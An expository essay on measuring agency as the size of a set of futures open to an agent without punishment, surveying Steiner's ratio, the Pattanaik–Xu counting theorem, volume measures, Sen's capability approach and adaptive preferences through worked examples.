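# Agency as the set of futures open to an agent without coercion, and how to measure its size

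## The definition and its four parts

Agency, on one definition, is the extent of the futures that an agent can foresee and bring about without anyone punishing it for trying. Someone who could move to another city, change trades or criticise the government, all without penalty, has more agency than someone who could do only one of these things. Writers in ethics, political philosophy and welfare economics have mostly discussed this idea as freedom, liberty or opportunity. Philosophers of action instead use "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally at all, which a prisoner keeps despite losing most of the futures that were open to them.

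The futures open to an agent make up an option set, which economists also call an opportunity set or a menu. An option is a course of action, or the future it leads to, that the agent can bring about by choosing it. The agent can choose only one option from the set. The definition has four conditions. Three apply to each future: the agent can foresee it, can influence whether it happens, and will not be punished for pursuing it. The fourth is that the set as a whole must have a size. Some of these conditions can hold without the others more easily than the short definition suggests.

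### What each condition requires

Foresight concerns what the agent knows or could work out. A villager who has never heard of a scholarship, and has no way to hear of it, cannot aim at the life it would pay for, even if the committee would have approved an application.

Influence concerns what the agent's choice changes. Everyone can foresee tomorrow's sunrise and nobody has more agency for it, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. To make the condition exact, compare the probability of a future if the agent pursues it with its probability if the agent does something else. A gap of 1 is complete control and a gap of 0 is none. Most things that people plan for lie somewhere between, so anyone who applies the condition has to decide how large a gap is enough. (Researchers who measure empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can transmit to the later states it observes,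 build on influence alone.)

Punishment is a different kind of obstacle. The political philosopher Ian Carter describes a pure case in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021). When Carter was ten, his father took him to the border between the two German states and showed him the strip of grass in front of the fence. His father told him that if he started across it, the soldier in the tower would shout at him to halt, and if he kept walking, the soldier would shoot. The boy could picture the walk and was physically able to make it, so only the penalty stood in the way. A mountain pass in winter can also kill someone who tries to cross it, but that danger is a cost rather than a punishment, because nobody arranges the cold to stop walkers.

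Size is a property of the whole set of futures. Comparing how much agency two agents have requires a rule that assigns each set a number, or at least ranks the sets. The obvious rule is to count the futures in each set. Other rules weight each future by its worth or its likelihood, and different rules can rank the same two people in opposite orders.

### Mira's four plans

Mira works in a factory and lives in housing that her employer owns. She can pursue only one of four plans in the coming year: keep her job (K), take a job in the next town (T), train as a nurse (N), or report unsafe machinery (R). There is one training place for two applicants, so N succeeds with probability 0.5, and if it fails she stays in K. The employer threatens to evict her if she reports, and she correctly believes the threat.

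The four conditions give different counts for Mira. She can foresee all four plans, so foresight alone gives 4. Influence alone gives 3 (K, T and R) if choosing a plan must be enough to bring it about, 4 if any influence will do, and 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 if each plan counts in proportion to its chance of success. Safety from punishment alone excludes R but keeps N, so the count is 3 (K, T and N). Foresight, influence and safety together give 2 on the strict reading of influence, 2.5 on the proportional reading and 3 on the loose one. All these counts weight the plans equally. A rule of size that weighted them by their worth would change the figures again, since nursing may matter more to Mira than the other three plans combined.

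T is an awkward case because Mira would presumably lose her rooms, which come with her current job, if she took the job in the next town. T stays in the set because the employer does not take the rooms back in order to keep her from going. She would lose the same home under R, and R is excluded only because of the employer's purpose. The punishment condition therefore makes the size of a person's agency depend partly on other people's reasons.

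### Freedom from what, and to do what

Philosophers distinguish specific freedom, the freedom to do one particular thing, from overall freedom, how free a person is in total. Whether Mira is free to report the machinery is a question about specific freedom, while the counts of 2, 2.5 and 3 are attempts to measure overall freedom. Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) was the first book devoted to measuring overall freedom. In the interview with Carter and Costella, he says that political theorists had long argued for "equal liberty" or "the most extensive liberty" without asking what it means to have more of it. Trying to answer that question led him to ask how action can be divided into units.

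MacCallum's *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) gives the standard analysis of specific freedoms. It holds that every claim that someone is free relates three things: an agent x is free from some constraint y to do or become z. Speakers often leave one of the three unstated. For example, "Smith is free to leave the country" may mean only that no law stops him, though a promise to stay, the duties of his job or the price of the passage might still do so. We cannot tell whether the remark is true until we know which of these obstacles the speaker had in mind. Likewise, if the law is decent, Mira is free from legal penalty to report the machinery, but she is not free from the threat of eviction to report it. Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* counts the belief in a single formula of this kind among the most widely accepted claims about liberty, and gives MacCallum's article much of the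 credit.

Isaiah Berlin separated negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, which is self-mastery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains the contrast using doors. Negative liberty is about how many are open, and positive liberty is about going through the right ones for the right reasons. MacCallum wanted to dissolve this division. He argued that every freedom is both from something and to do something, and that the two camps disagree over how to fill the three places: who the agent is (the whole person, or a rational "higher self"), what counts as a constraint, and which actions or conditions matter.

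Disputes over the second place affect the punishment condition. Berlin did not think that poverty limits negative liberty, but many later theorists of negative liberty disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if I try to take a jacket from a shop when I can't pay for it, the shopkeeper or someone else will probably stop me or make me suffer for it. On that view, penalties enforce prices, so the "without punishment" condition removes far more options than those that bad employers threaten to punish.

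Option counting belongs to what Berlin called negative liberty, and an argument from that tradition applies to it. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave who wanted nothing beyond his lot would be perfectly free, and a person could become freer by giving up desires. Defenders of negative liberty therefore consider whatever a person *might* want to do. For the same reason, N belongs in Mira's set whether or not she wants to be a nurse.

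MacCallum's formula, "x is free from y to do z", easily covers influence and punishment, since either can be the constraint y. It covers foresight only if ignorance counts as a constraint, which is disputable. It does not cover size, because it describes one freedom at a time and has no rule for adding freedoms together.

### Opportunity and process

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is what a person is able to achieve, and the process aspect is whether the person achieves it by their own choice, without being forced by others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he illustrates this with Kim, who would like to spend Sunday at home. In the first version, Kim does so. In the second, thugs drag him out and dump him in a gutter, which ruins both his opportunity and the process. In the third, the thugs order him to stay indoors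 and threaten to punish him severely if he goes out, and he stays in, as he had already intended.

The order to stay in plainly damages the process. Sen argues that whether it also damages Kim's opportunities depends on how broadly one understands opportunity. Kim gets the outcome he preferred, so he loses nothing in the narrow sense, but he does lose opportunity in the broader sense, which includes the alternatives he could have chosen. If Mira had always intended to keep her job, she is in Kim's position. The threat doesn't change how her year will go, but it still spoils R.

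An option set records a person's opportunities, and the capability approach, which Sen founded, judges people's lives largely by such sets. Because of the punishment condition, the set also reflects some of the process of choosing, but not all of it. Suppose the employer drew up Mira's list of plans and she could safely pick any of them. Her set would be the same size as if she had drawn up the list herself, though she would have controlled much less of the process.

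### The Axio posts

Axio, a project that publishes a blog and a series of papers on agency, has given one explicit recent statement of the definition. The blog post *The Ethics of Viability* (2025) describes agency as "the structural capacity of an agent to generate, navigate, and defend futures" and defines harm as the reduction of an agent's viable futures. The project's papers are signed, and *The Axionic Injunction* (2025) lists David McFadzean and the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as its authors.

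A companion post of the same day, *Risk Is Harm* (2025), extends this to probabilities. Raising a person's chance of death from 2% to 8% is already harm, whether or not the person dies, and someone who locks a stranger into a room of a burning hospital harms the stranger as soon as the door closes. The post exempts ambient risk, the background danger that everyone shares, and counts only what an agent adds to it. An attractive consequence is that the size of an option set depends on how likely each future is as well as on which futures it contains. The extension also has an odd result for Mira. If the other applicant had not applied, she would have been certain to get the training place, so by applying he cut the probability of one of her futures from 1 to 0.5. Read literally, the definition implies that he harmed her. One could reply that competition is part of the shared background, but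 then whether an act is harmful depends heavily on what counts as background. McFadzean defines harm more narrowly, as the irreversible destruction of what another agent needs in order to be an agent, and permits competition outright. Consent also cancels harm in that account, even when it leaves the consenting agent with fewer options.

The blog's earlier posts defined harm by what the victim cares about. According to *Axionic Agency Research*, an archive of notes by an AI that studied the project, *What Counts as Harm* (2025) defined it as a non-consensual loss of capacity to pursue or maintain valued goals. By December, *The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025) defined it as the non-consensual collapse of another agent's "option-space", with no mention of value. The two definitions give different answers if the nursing school closes and Mira never wanted to be a nurse, because she loses an option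 but no valued goal.

The definition of coercion also changed. The archive's summary of *What Counts As Coercion*, a post from May 2025, defines it as a credible threat of actual harm to gain compliance, and each part of the definition excludes some cases. A child's threat to turn you into a frog is not credible. An announcement of harm that will come whatever you do is not a threat in this sense. Disappointment is not actual harm unless something material follows from it, and a prison sentence imposed as punishment is not meant to gain compliance. Mira's employer meets all four conditions. *The Ethics of Viability*, from December, instead defines coercion as harm used to control another's future, which requires no threat. The stranger in the burning hospital is therefore coerced under the December definition, but subjected only to force under the May one.

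It matters which of these one uses, because a threat need not make a future impossible. *violence vs coercion* (2025), from September, draws the line there: violence deletes futures, while coercion leaves them technically available and attaches a dreadful cost. R would then remain among Mira's futures, and the threat would reduce her agency only if "viable" excludes futures that are too costly to choose. (There is also a worry about circularity, since *The Agency Protection Principle* explains agency as, in part, the absence of coercion.)

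The posts also disagree on whether agency can be added up across people. *Upgrading Liberty* (2025) says an intervention is justified if and only if it increases net agency, which requires a common unit. *The Ethics of Viability* denies that one person's agency can be summed with another's or traded against it, though this still allows for measuring a single person's set of futures.

An unsigned derivation titled *Agency* tries to measure the agency of a single commuter on a city grid. It first counts the roads out of the present junction, which gives 4 at a crossroads and 1 on a one-way street but misses dead ends. Counting all the routes ahead treats a highway and a rough gravel track alike. If each block of gravel carries a 50% chance of a flat tyre, a driver gets through ten blocks without one about once in a thousand attempts, so the derivation next weights routes by their chance of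 success. This measures where the commuter is likely to end up, but not where the commuter wants to go. The last method counts achievable goals, but whether a driver can have the final parking space depends on whether somebody else wants it too. *Agency* therefore drops individual scores and scores the whole society. That seems premature, because Mira's chance of the training place is a definite number, 0.5, even though it depends on the other applicant and would change if he withdrew.

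## Counting the options

The simplest way to measure the size of a set of options is to count them, giving each the same weight. Political philosophers have defended versions of this rule since the early 1980s, and in 1990 two economists proved that it is the only rule that satisfies three seemingly mild assumptions.

### Steiner's ratio

Most people readily say that one person is freer than another, but hesitate when asked what makes it true. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner starts from that hesitation in *How Free* (1983). He asks whether a dirt farmer in the Appalachians really has more liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison, and whether the average Russian was less free than an Englishman queuing for unemployment benefit.

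Steiner's answer is a ratio, which Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, writes as F/(F + U). F is the number of actions that a person is free to do, and U is the number that other people prevent her from doing. If the employer's threat puts R in U and Mira's other three plans are in F, she scores 3/4. (Carter counts only physical prevention as unfreedom, so for him R would belong in F and she would score 4/4.)

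The ratio includes U to separate freedom from ability. Steiner argues that adding up only the actions open to someone would show what she can do but not how much other people have closed off. Matthew Kramer, who defends a similar measure in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), illustrates this with two people who can't walk more than 100 metres. One has a disability, and the other could walk further if people did not systematically assault her. Kramer thinks a measure of freedom has to reflect the difference. Only the assaulted woman's longer walks count towards U.

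It is less clear how to treat things a person simply can't do, such as flying to Alpha Centauri. There are infinitely many of them, so including them in U would make the denominator infinite. In *Bivalent Social Freedom*, Huseynli (2023) counts people as free to do whatever nobody else prevents, but that makes F infinite instead. Kramer leaves mere inabilities out of both F and U. Carter and Steiner reply that this doesn't help him, because people can use their abilities to acquire new ones, and the laws of nature set no limit on how many.

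Even with finite numbers, the reasons for including both F and U don't determine how to combine them. Cote points out that Steiner argues only that freedom should rise with the number of actions a person can do and fall with the number that others prevent. Many formulas meet both conditions. Suppose Ann is free to do 10 things and others prevent her from doing 5, while Ben is free to do 100 and others prevent him from doing 60.

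| Formula | Ann | Ben | Who is freer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/(F + U), Steiner's ratio | 0.67 | 0.63 | Ann |
| F/(1 + U) | 1.67 | 1.64 | Ann |
| F − U | 5 | 40 | Ben |
| F²/(F + U), Kramer's version | 6.67 | 62.5 | Ben |

Steiner's ratio also can't exceed 1. Someone whom nobody prevents from doing anything scores 1, whether she can do four things or four thousand. Kramer squares the numerator because he thinks what people can do should matter more than what others stop them from doing. This removes the limit, since F²/(F + U) is F when U is 0, but as Cote says, the exponent 2 is arbitrary. The original ratio also doesn't measure how much freer one person is than another. Squaring everyone's score would keep the ranking but change the gaps between scores, and Steiner gives no reason to prefer the gaps his ratio gives.

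### Why value should stay out of the count

Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* adopts Steiner's ratio and adds an argument for keeping value out of it, which depends on a distinction between freedom's specific and non-specific value. Freedom of worship has specific value for someone to whom worship matters. Freedom has non-specific value if there are reasons to want it that don't depend on the value of any particular thing it allows. People want more money before they have any idea what they will spend it on, so they value it non-specifically even though it is only a means.

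Carter gives several reasons for thinking that freedom has value apart from the particular things it lets a person do. A prisoner who is suddenly freed feels joy without having any particular activity in mind. People's aims change, so someone who doesn't know what she will want in ten years has a reason to want plenty of options. Liberals want the state to stay neutral between ways of life, which makes it hard for the state to decide which freedoms are worthwhile. Finally, running one's own life involves taking risks, making compromises and admitting mistakes, which a person can do in almost any activity.

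If freedom is valuable as such, then the value of a set of freedoms depends partly on how much freedom it contains. That amount can't depend on how valuable the particular freedoms are, because "more freedom" would then only mean "more of the other things we value". So it must be possible to say how much freedom people have without ranking the things they are free to do. Carter measures it by the number of actions open to a person and how far those actions extend in space and time.

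The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka hold that only particular freedoms matter, such as freedom of speech or conscience, and that talk of a total adds nothing. In Carter and Costella, Carter agrees that a total would be redundant if it weighted each freedom by its value, since we could simply protect the valuable freedoms. But he objects that Dworkin and Kymlicka considered only totals of that kind. Kramer takes a middle position, measuring freedoms first by physical extent and then using multipliers to give important ones more weight. Carter thinks the multipliers bring back the confusion, because they still depend on the relative value of particular freedoms.

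I find the premise plausible, but it doesn't justify equal weights. If Mira doesn't know what she will want, the argument from changing aims gives her reason to value each option by the chance that she will want it, and she may know that she is more likely to want nursing than an extra night shift. Equal weights would follow only if she had no idea which options she was more likely to want. Cote also points out that Carter's argument rules out weighting options by their value, but not giving extra weight to options that are unlike the ones a person already has.

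### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Economists came to counting by asking what conditions a ranking of option sets should meet, rather than by looking for a quantity in the world. They then worked out which rankings meet those conditions. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, introduced three such conditions, or axioms.

Write A ≿ B for "set A offers at least as much freedom as set B", A ~ B for a tie, and A ≻ B for strictly more. There are finitely many possible options, and every set contains at least one. The ranking is transitive, so if A ≿ B and B ≿ C then A ≿ C. It need not be able to compare every pair of sets, although it turns out that it can. The axioms are:

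- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options are better than one.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Giving two people the same new option, or taking the same option from both, never changes which of them is freer.

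The only ranking that satisfies all three is the cardinality rule, under which A ≿ B if and only if A has at least as many members as B. Foster (2010) gives an accessible proof in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. A slightly simplified version follows.

The first step is to prove that sets of the same size tie. For sets of one option, this is the indifference axiom. Suppose it holds for sets of size k − 1, and take two sets A and B of size k. If they share an option, remove it from both. The remainders have size k − 1, so they tie, and by independence A and B tie too. If A and B share nothing, replace one option in B with an option a from A to make a new set, C. C shares a with A and its other options with B, so C ~ A and C ~ B. By transitivity, A ~ B.

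The second step shows that adding an option always increases freedom. Let x be an option outside A, and let a be any member of A. Strict monotonicity gives {a, x} ≻ {a}. Independence preserves this ranking as we add the other members of A to both sides, one at a time, so A ∪ {x} ≻ A.

Step 3 shows that larger sets rank above smaller ones. If A has more members than B, we can remove options from A until the remaining set, D, is the same size as B. Then A ≻ D by step 2 and D ~ B by step 1, so A ≻ B. Together with step 1, this fixes the ranking of every pair of sets.

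The axioms imply that a choice between Mira's present job and a similar one in the next town, {K, T}, gives her exactly as much freedom as a choice between becoming a nurse and exposing a dangerous employer, {N, R}. By indifference, {K} ~ {N}, and adding T to both gives {K, T} ~ {N, T}. Likewise, {T} ~ {R}, and adding N to both gives {N, T} ~ {N, R}. So {K, T} ~ {N, R}. If we count K, T and N as open to her, lifting the threat would raise her count from 3 to 4, and so would the offer of another job on the same factory floor.

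The cardinality rule can't produce the earlier figure of 2.5, which gave N half weight, because in this framework an option is either in the set or outside it. Foster suggests a generalisation in which options belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1, and the measure adds up the degrees or some increasing function of them. Adding up the degrees themselves would give 2.5 again. Foster conjectures that suitably extended axioms lead to such sums, but leaves the question open.

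### Doubts about the axioms

Pattanaik and Xu call the rule "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options", and Cote reports that they presented their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. If three plausible assumptions lead to an implausible rule, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. In their example, the indifference axiom implies that having only a red car gives as much freedom as having only a train. The independence axiom then implies that a red car and a blue car give as much freedom as a train and a blue car, though most people would say that the train adds more.

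Sen is among the critics of strict monotonicity. He argues that someone who already has interesting lives open to her gains no freedom from also having the option of being beheaded at dawn.

Foster weakens independence and strict monotonicity in turn and finds that neither is the source of the problem. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, just one more ranking is allowed, the trivial one on which all sets tie. Next, suppose we keep only half of independence, so that adding the same option to two sets can't reverse their order or make them impossible to compare, but may turn a strict difference into a tie. This seems reasonable, since the new option might be so good that nothing else in either set matters. The weaker axiom allows rules that count options up to some limit and then stop. With a limit of two, Mira has as much freedom as anyone can have when only K and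 T are open to her, so lifting the threat adds nothing.

All of these rules still depend only on the number of options. They share the indifference axiom, which Foster identifies as the main source of the result. This axiom, "no choice, no freedom", implies that someone whose only option is a job she loves is no freer than someone whose only option is a job she hates. Foster thinks this is defensible if we know only that the options are different. Usually we know more, because people have preferences, and then anyone who keeps the axiom has to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

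On this reading, counting is a rule for people who know almost nothing about the options. A different measure, from Kenneth Arrow, supports this. It averages over the preferences a person might turn out to have, and Foster notes that it can reduce to counting the options when every possible ordering of them is equally likely.

### Freedom without choice

Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, responds that the axioms conflate freedom with freedom of choice. He argues that economists tend to use "freedom" as short for "freedom of choice", although a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. He thinks that drawing this distinction correctly solves the problems the axioms raise and helps with disputes about whether preferences and similarity matter.

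The distinction between freedom and freedom of choice matters most for the indifference axiom. Suppose Clara and David can each do exactly one thing. Other people have closed off one alternative to Clara and ninety-nine to David, and both lack the ability to do anything else. Neither has any choice, so they rank equally under the axiom. Steiner's ratio gives Clara 1/2 and David 1/100. We can accept both results if the axiom is about freedom of choice and the ratio is about freedom.

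Steiner's ratio ranks sets exactly as the cardinality rule does if other people prevent every option outside a person's set. With n possible options, F + U then equals n, so the ratio is the size of the set divided by n. The two measures disagree only when nature or lack of ability, rather than other people, has closed some of the options.

Cote doubts that economists need Carter's distinction to account for prevention. They could pair each option set with an "anti-set" of the actions that others prevent, and let freedom fall as the anti-set grows. But they would then have to give up the indifference axiom, because Clara and David have anti-sets of different sizes. Cote is more certain of that axiom than of almost anything else in the subject, and Carter's distinction offers a way to keep it.

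Defining agency as a set of open futures doesn't settle this dispute, but it fits the economists' framework better than Steiner's. Agency then depends on which futures are open. Prevention reduces it only by removing futures from the set, with no separate penalty for the number that other people have closed. Clara and David would therefore have the same agency by a simple count, because each has one open future.

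### Neutrality between values

Another defence treats counting as one part of a larger measure. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett (2015) starts from the liberal view that the state should stay neutral in at least some of its citizens' disputes about what is worth doing. The familiar reasons are that officials may be wrong about what is valuable, everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living, and acting on one's own values is part of a good life. A state that accepts these reasons and wants to avoid reducing its citizens' freedom also needs a reasonably neutral measure of freedom.

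Garnett argues that, at first sight, the reasons for neutrality favour measuring the variety of options rather than their number. If I am sure that the blue car is the best way to travel, but I might be mistaken, having a train as an alternative is better insurance than having a red car. A state that allowed only heterosexual marriage but issued the licences in a wide choice of fonts would offer many options but very little room to live differently. Similarly, a choice of five hundred identical cans of Coke is hardly better than a choice of fifty.

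The number of options still matters because judgements about variety aren't neutral either. Being a poet seems very different from being a baseball pitcher, while being a pitcher seems similar to being a shortstop, another baseball position. Someone who sorted jobs by their first letter would put the poet with the pitcher. We sort them differently because of practical interests that most of us share, so a state that measures variety has to rely on those interests. A person with unusual interests could lose out, because the state might treat two options as near-duplicates when she cares about the difference. Counting gives her some protection, since each option adds something even if officials can't see what is special about it. Garnett concludes that a neutral measure should combine the value of particular freedoms, their variety and their number. The weight given to number depends on the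 strength of the reasons for neutrality, which Garnett leaves to further philosophical argument.

That weight may be small. Garnett gives the example of two people who disagree completely about abortion but still agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion. The more people agree about which options are similar, the less neutrality a state gives up by measuring variety, and the less it needs a separate count.

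The economist Robert Sugden objects that counting isn't neutral. Before we can count actions we have to divide them into units, and he asks why Carter's physical units should take priority over those a biologist or an artist would choose. He concludes that opportunity is valuable as such and that nobody can measure it, which would break the link between value and measurement that Carter's argument depends on. Carter replies that the definition of freedom must not contain ethical terms, but that we may have ethical reasons for choosing one definition over another. Garnett broadly agrees. People who value room for individuality have something fairly definite in mind, and their reasons for valuing it can help them decide what to count. I think this answers the charge that any choice of units must be arbitrary, but it leaves open whether Carter's are the right ones.

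### From number to volume

Counting also has to be modified when a set is infinite. Someone with £20 to spend on bread and milk, in any quantities, can choose from infinitely many combinations, and so can someone with £40. In *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) treat each such set as a closed and bounded region in a space with one dimension per good, and show that different groups of axioms lead to different numerical measures of freedom.

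Volume is the most direct replacement for the number of options, because it still gives every combination the same weight. With an income of m and two goods at prices p and q, the affordable combinations form a triangle with sides m/p and m/q, so its area is m²/(2pq). Suppose bread costs £2 a loaf and milk £1 a litre. A person with £20 can buy up to 10 loaves or 20 litres, and the area is 100. If the price of bread falls to £1, the area rises to 200. If bread instead costs £1 and milk £2, the area is still 100, even though the person can now buy up to 20 loaves but only 10 litres.

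Volume gives some odd results. Doubling a person's income multiplies the volume by 4 when there are two goods and by 1,024 when there are ten, so the ratio doesn't measure how many times freer the person has become. Adding a single new combination leaves the volume unchanged, which conflicts with the idea behind strict monotonicity. If the government bans milk, the triangle shrinks to a line with no area, and someone who can still buy ten loaves gets the same score as someone who can buy nothing.

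Carter's physical measure is close to a volume as well. He divides space and time into a grid of equal cells so that each person has a finite number of possible actions. Cote asks why Carter needs the grid when he could measure the region of space and time that a person, and the events she could cause, might occupy. Someone with twice the region doesn't necessarily have twice the freedom, even though we can measure such regions precisely. We can measure income exactly too, but doubling it doesn't usually double a person's welfare. Cote suggests that space and time may likewise have diminishing returns, with each addition increasing freedom less than the last.

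## Capability: the lives a person has reason to value

Amartya Sen argues that measuring how much freedom an option set gives requires judging what the options are worth. Under the cardinality rule, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, and Sen takes this as a reason to reject the rule. The same objection applies to measuring volume, because a large region of possible actions may contain nothing anyone would want to do.

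### From income to lives

Before we can value options, we have to decide what they consist of. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) starts from the economist's usual answer, the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods a person can afford. But goods are only means, and people differ in what they can do with them. Someone with a high metabolic rate needs more food, and so more income, to be as well nourished as other people. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they may differ greatly in how well they can get around.

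Sen therefore describes options as combinations of functionings, the things a person does or is. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, give as examples being well nourished, being protected from the elements, and spending time with family and friends. A conversion factor is anything that affects how much functioning a person gets out of given goods. Some are personal, such as metabolism or pregnancy, and some are natural, such as climate. Others are social. Adam Smith noted that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame differ between societies. The capability set contains every combination of functionings the person could achieve.

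Suppose Omar and Paul each have £100 a week to spend on three functionings: eating well, getting about town, and having friends round. Paul has a higher metabolic rate than Omar. He also uses a wheelchair, and the local buses have no ramps, so he has to take taxis.

| Weekly cost | Omar | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Eating well | £50 | £60 |
| Getting about | £20 | £50 |
| Having friends round | £30 | £30 |

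If a person either has or lacks each of the three functionings, there are eight possible combinations. Omar can afford all eight, since the three functionings together cost him £100. Paul can afford only six, because eating well and getting about would cost him £110 and all three would cost £140. So the two men have the same income but different capability sets. If the town fitted ramps to its buses and Paul's travel cost fell to £20, he could eat well and get about for £80, and his capability set would grow although his income stayed the same.

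Counting shows that Paul has less, but the ratio of six to eight is a poor measure of how much less. The two combinations he can't afford are the only ones in which a person both eats well and gets about. One of the six he can afford is the life with none of the three functionings, and counting gives it the same weight as any other. Sen accepts that we have to weight functionings to reach an overall figure, and that choosing the weights is unavoidably a value judgement.

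### Two kinds of freedom, and the word "agency"

Sen uses "agency" to discuss a person's goals, not the size of her option set. Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the published version of his 1984 Dewey Lectures, argues that well-being and agency are two perspectives on a person and that neither can be reduced to the other. A person's well-being is how well her own life goes. Her agency goals are all the goals she has reason to adopt, which may include helping other people or serving a cause. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes how Sen later combined this distinction with the one between achieving something and being free to achieve it. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve a good life for oneself, and agency freedom is the freedom to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

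Mira's option of reporting the unsafe machinery (R) shows the difference between well-being freedom and agency freedom. Suppose reporting would not benefit her but might save a colleague from injury. If the employer withdrew the threat of eviction, her well-being freedom would hardly change, because R would still not be the best plan for her own life. Her agency freedom would grow, because she could protect her colleagues without losing her home. She might still choose R, since rational agency in Sen's sense includes the power to disregard one's own well-being out of commitment, as Silva-Leander (2011) notes in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*.

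Agency as the size of an option set is closer to Sen's agency freedom than to his well-being freedom, because the set can include futures that are not good for the agent. But agency freedom depends on the person's goals, so a new option that serves none of Mira's goals would enlarge her option set without changing her agency freedom. Axio's earlier definition of harm refers to valued goals, which makes it closer to Sen's usage than Axio's later definition is.

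### The value of the best option

The simplest way to take worth into account is to value an option set at the worth of its best member. This is the indirect utility rule, which standard consumer theory applies to budget sets. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if A contains an option at least as good as everything in B.

Foster derives the rule from axioms similar to those that lead to counting. He keeps his weakened versions of strict monotonicity and independence, but replaces the indifference axiom with an extension axiom: {a} ≿ {b} if and only if the person finds a at least as good as b. He also adds a composition axiom, under which a set that offers at least as much freedom as each of B and D also offers at least as much as their union.

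To prove this, let a be the best option in A. By the extension axiom, {a} ranks at least as high as {x} for every x in A, so by composition {a} ranks at least as high as A. But A contains a, and extra options never reduce freedom, so A also ranks at least as high as {a}. Every set therefore ties with its best member, and the extension axiom ranks the best members. Counting options violates composition because {a} ties with {c} and with {d}, but {c, d} ranks above {a}.

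The indirect utility rule ranks three excellent options above three dreadful ones, as Sen wants, but he finds it too narrow because it gives no weight to the options a person doesn't choose. If we remove everything from a consumer's budget set except her favourite bundle, the rule implies that she has lost nothing. Sen's counterexample, which Silva-Leander traces to a 1980 paper, compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. Neither eats, and they may be in the same physical condition, but the person who is fasting could have eaten. A rule based only on what each person ends up with leaves out this difference.

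Sen suggests two ways to record the difference. We can treat choosing as a functioning in its own right, which a person loses when she has nothing to choose between. Or we can describe what she achieves together with the alternatives she had, writing x/S for "choosing x from the set S". If S shrinks to T and she still ends up with x, her achievement changes from x/S to x/T.

This redescription undermines property α, a standard axiom of rational choice. It requires that if someone chooses x from a large set, she also chooses x from any smaller set that contains it. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper. If the government insisted that people read nothing else, he might pick another paper, or none. Similarly, a person may prefer fasting to eating when food is available, but not want to go without food when there is none. If we write the options as x/S and x/T, these choices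 don't violate α, but only because α no longer requires anything.

The new notation also preserves the form of the indirect utility rule, since the value of a set is still the value of what the person chooses from it. But we still need to know how much better x/S is than x/T. That depends on how much freedom the extra options in S provide, which is what the rule was supposed to measure.

Another approach combines quality with number. Suppose Mira ranks nursing (N) first, then the job in the next town (T), then her present job (K), then reporting (R), and ignore for now the risk that she won't get the training place. Foster scores a set's quality by counting how many of the possible options its best member beats or equals, including itself. {N} scores 4 for quality and 1 for number, and {K, T} scores 3 for quality and 2 for number. A rule that puts quality first and uses number only to break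 ties ranks {N} higher, and one that puts number first ranks {K, T} higher. A rule that requires quality and number to agree can't rank the two sets, and averaging the two scores gives each set 2.5.

Another fault of averaging is that adding the same option to two sets can reverse their ranking. In Foster's example, one set has three options, the best of which scores 7, and the other has four, the best of which scores 5. Averaging the number of options with the best score gives 5 for the first set and 4.5 for the second. If we add an option that scores 8 to both sets, the averages become 6 and 6.5. All of these combined rules also give some credit for any extra option, so Sen's example of being beheaded at dawn counts against them too.

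### Becoming freer by wanting less

Berlin's contented slave, who wants nothing more than he has, is a problem for any measure that relies on a person's own preferences. Sen raises a similar problem for measures of happiness. A disabled man who has resigned himself to his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies may be as happy as anyone else, so measuring his happiness wouldn't reveal that he can't move about freely.

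Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, makes the problem precise with the case of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. One way to compare his options before and after the ban, {doctor, farmer} and {farmer}, is to pool them and count how many of the best options in the pool each set contains. By his original preferences, the best option is being a doctor, so the sets score 1 and 0 and the ban has made him less free. By his new preferences, the best option is farming, which is in both sets, so each scores 1 and Bob appears to have regained all his lost freedom by changing his preferences.

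Sen speaks of lives that people value and *have reason to value*, and Bob may still have reason to value a medical career that he has talked himself out of wanting. Applying this idea requires a way to determine what people have reason to value. *On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) proposes using the preferences that a reasonable person in the agent's situation could have. Since a reasonable person in Bob's situation could prefer medicine, the ban makes Bob less free however he feels about it now. Reasonable people can differ, so in one version of the proposal an option counts if at least one reasonable person would choose it from the set.

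Romero-Medina (1998), in *More on Preference and Freedom*, objects that this version can rank a choice between three ways to die above a choice between life and death. Suppose the only possible options are life in prison, beheading, hanging and the electric chair. If only the three executions are available, reasonable people might choose different ones, so all three count. If only prison and hanging are available, every reasonable person chooses prison, so only one option counts. Romero-Medina would instead count the available options that a reasonable person might choose if every possible option were available. Only prison then counts, so the three executions score 0.

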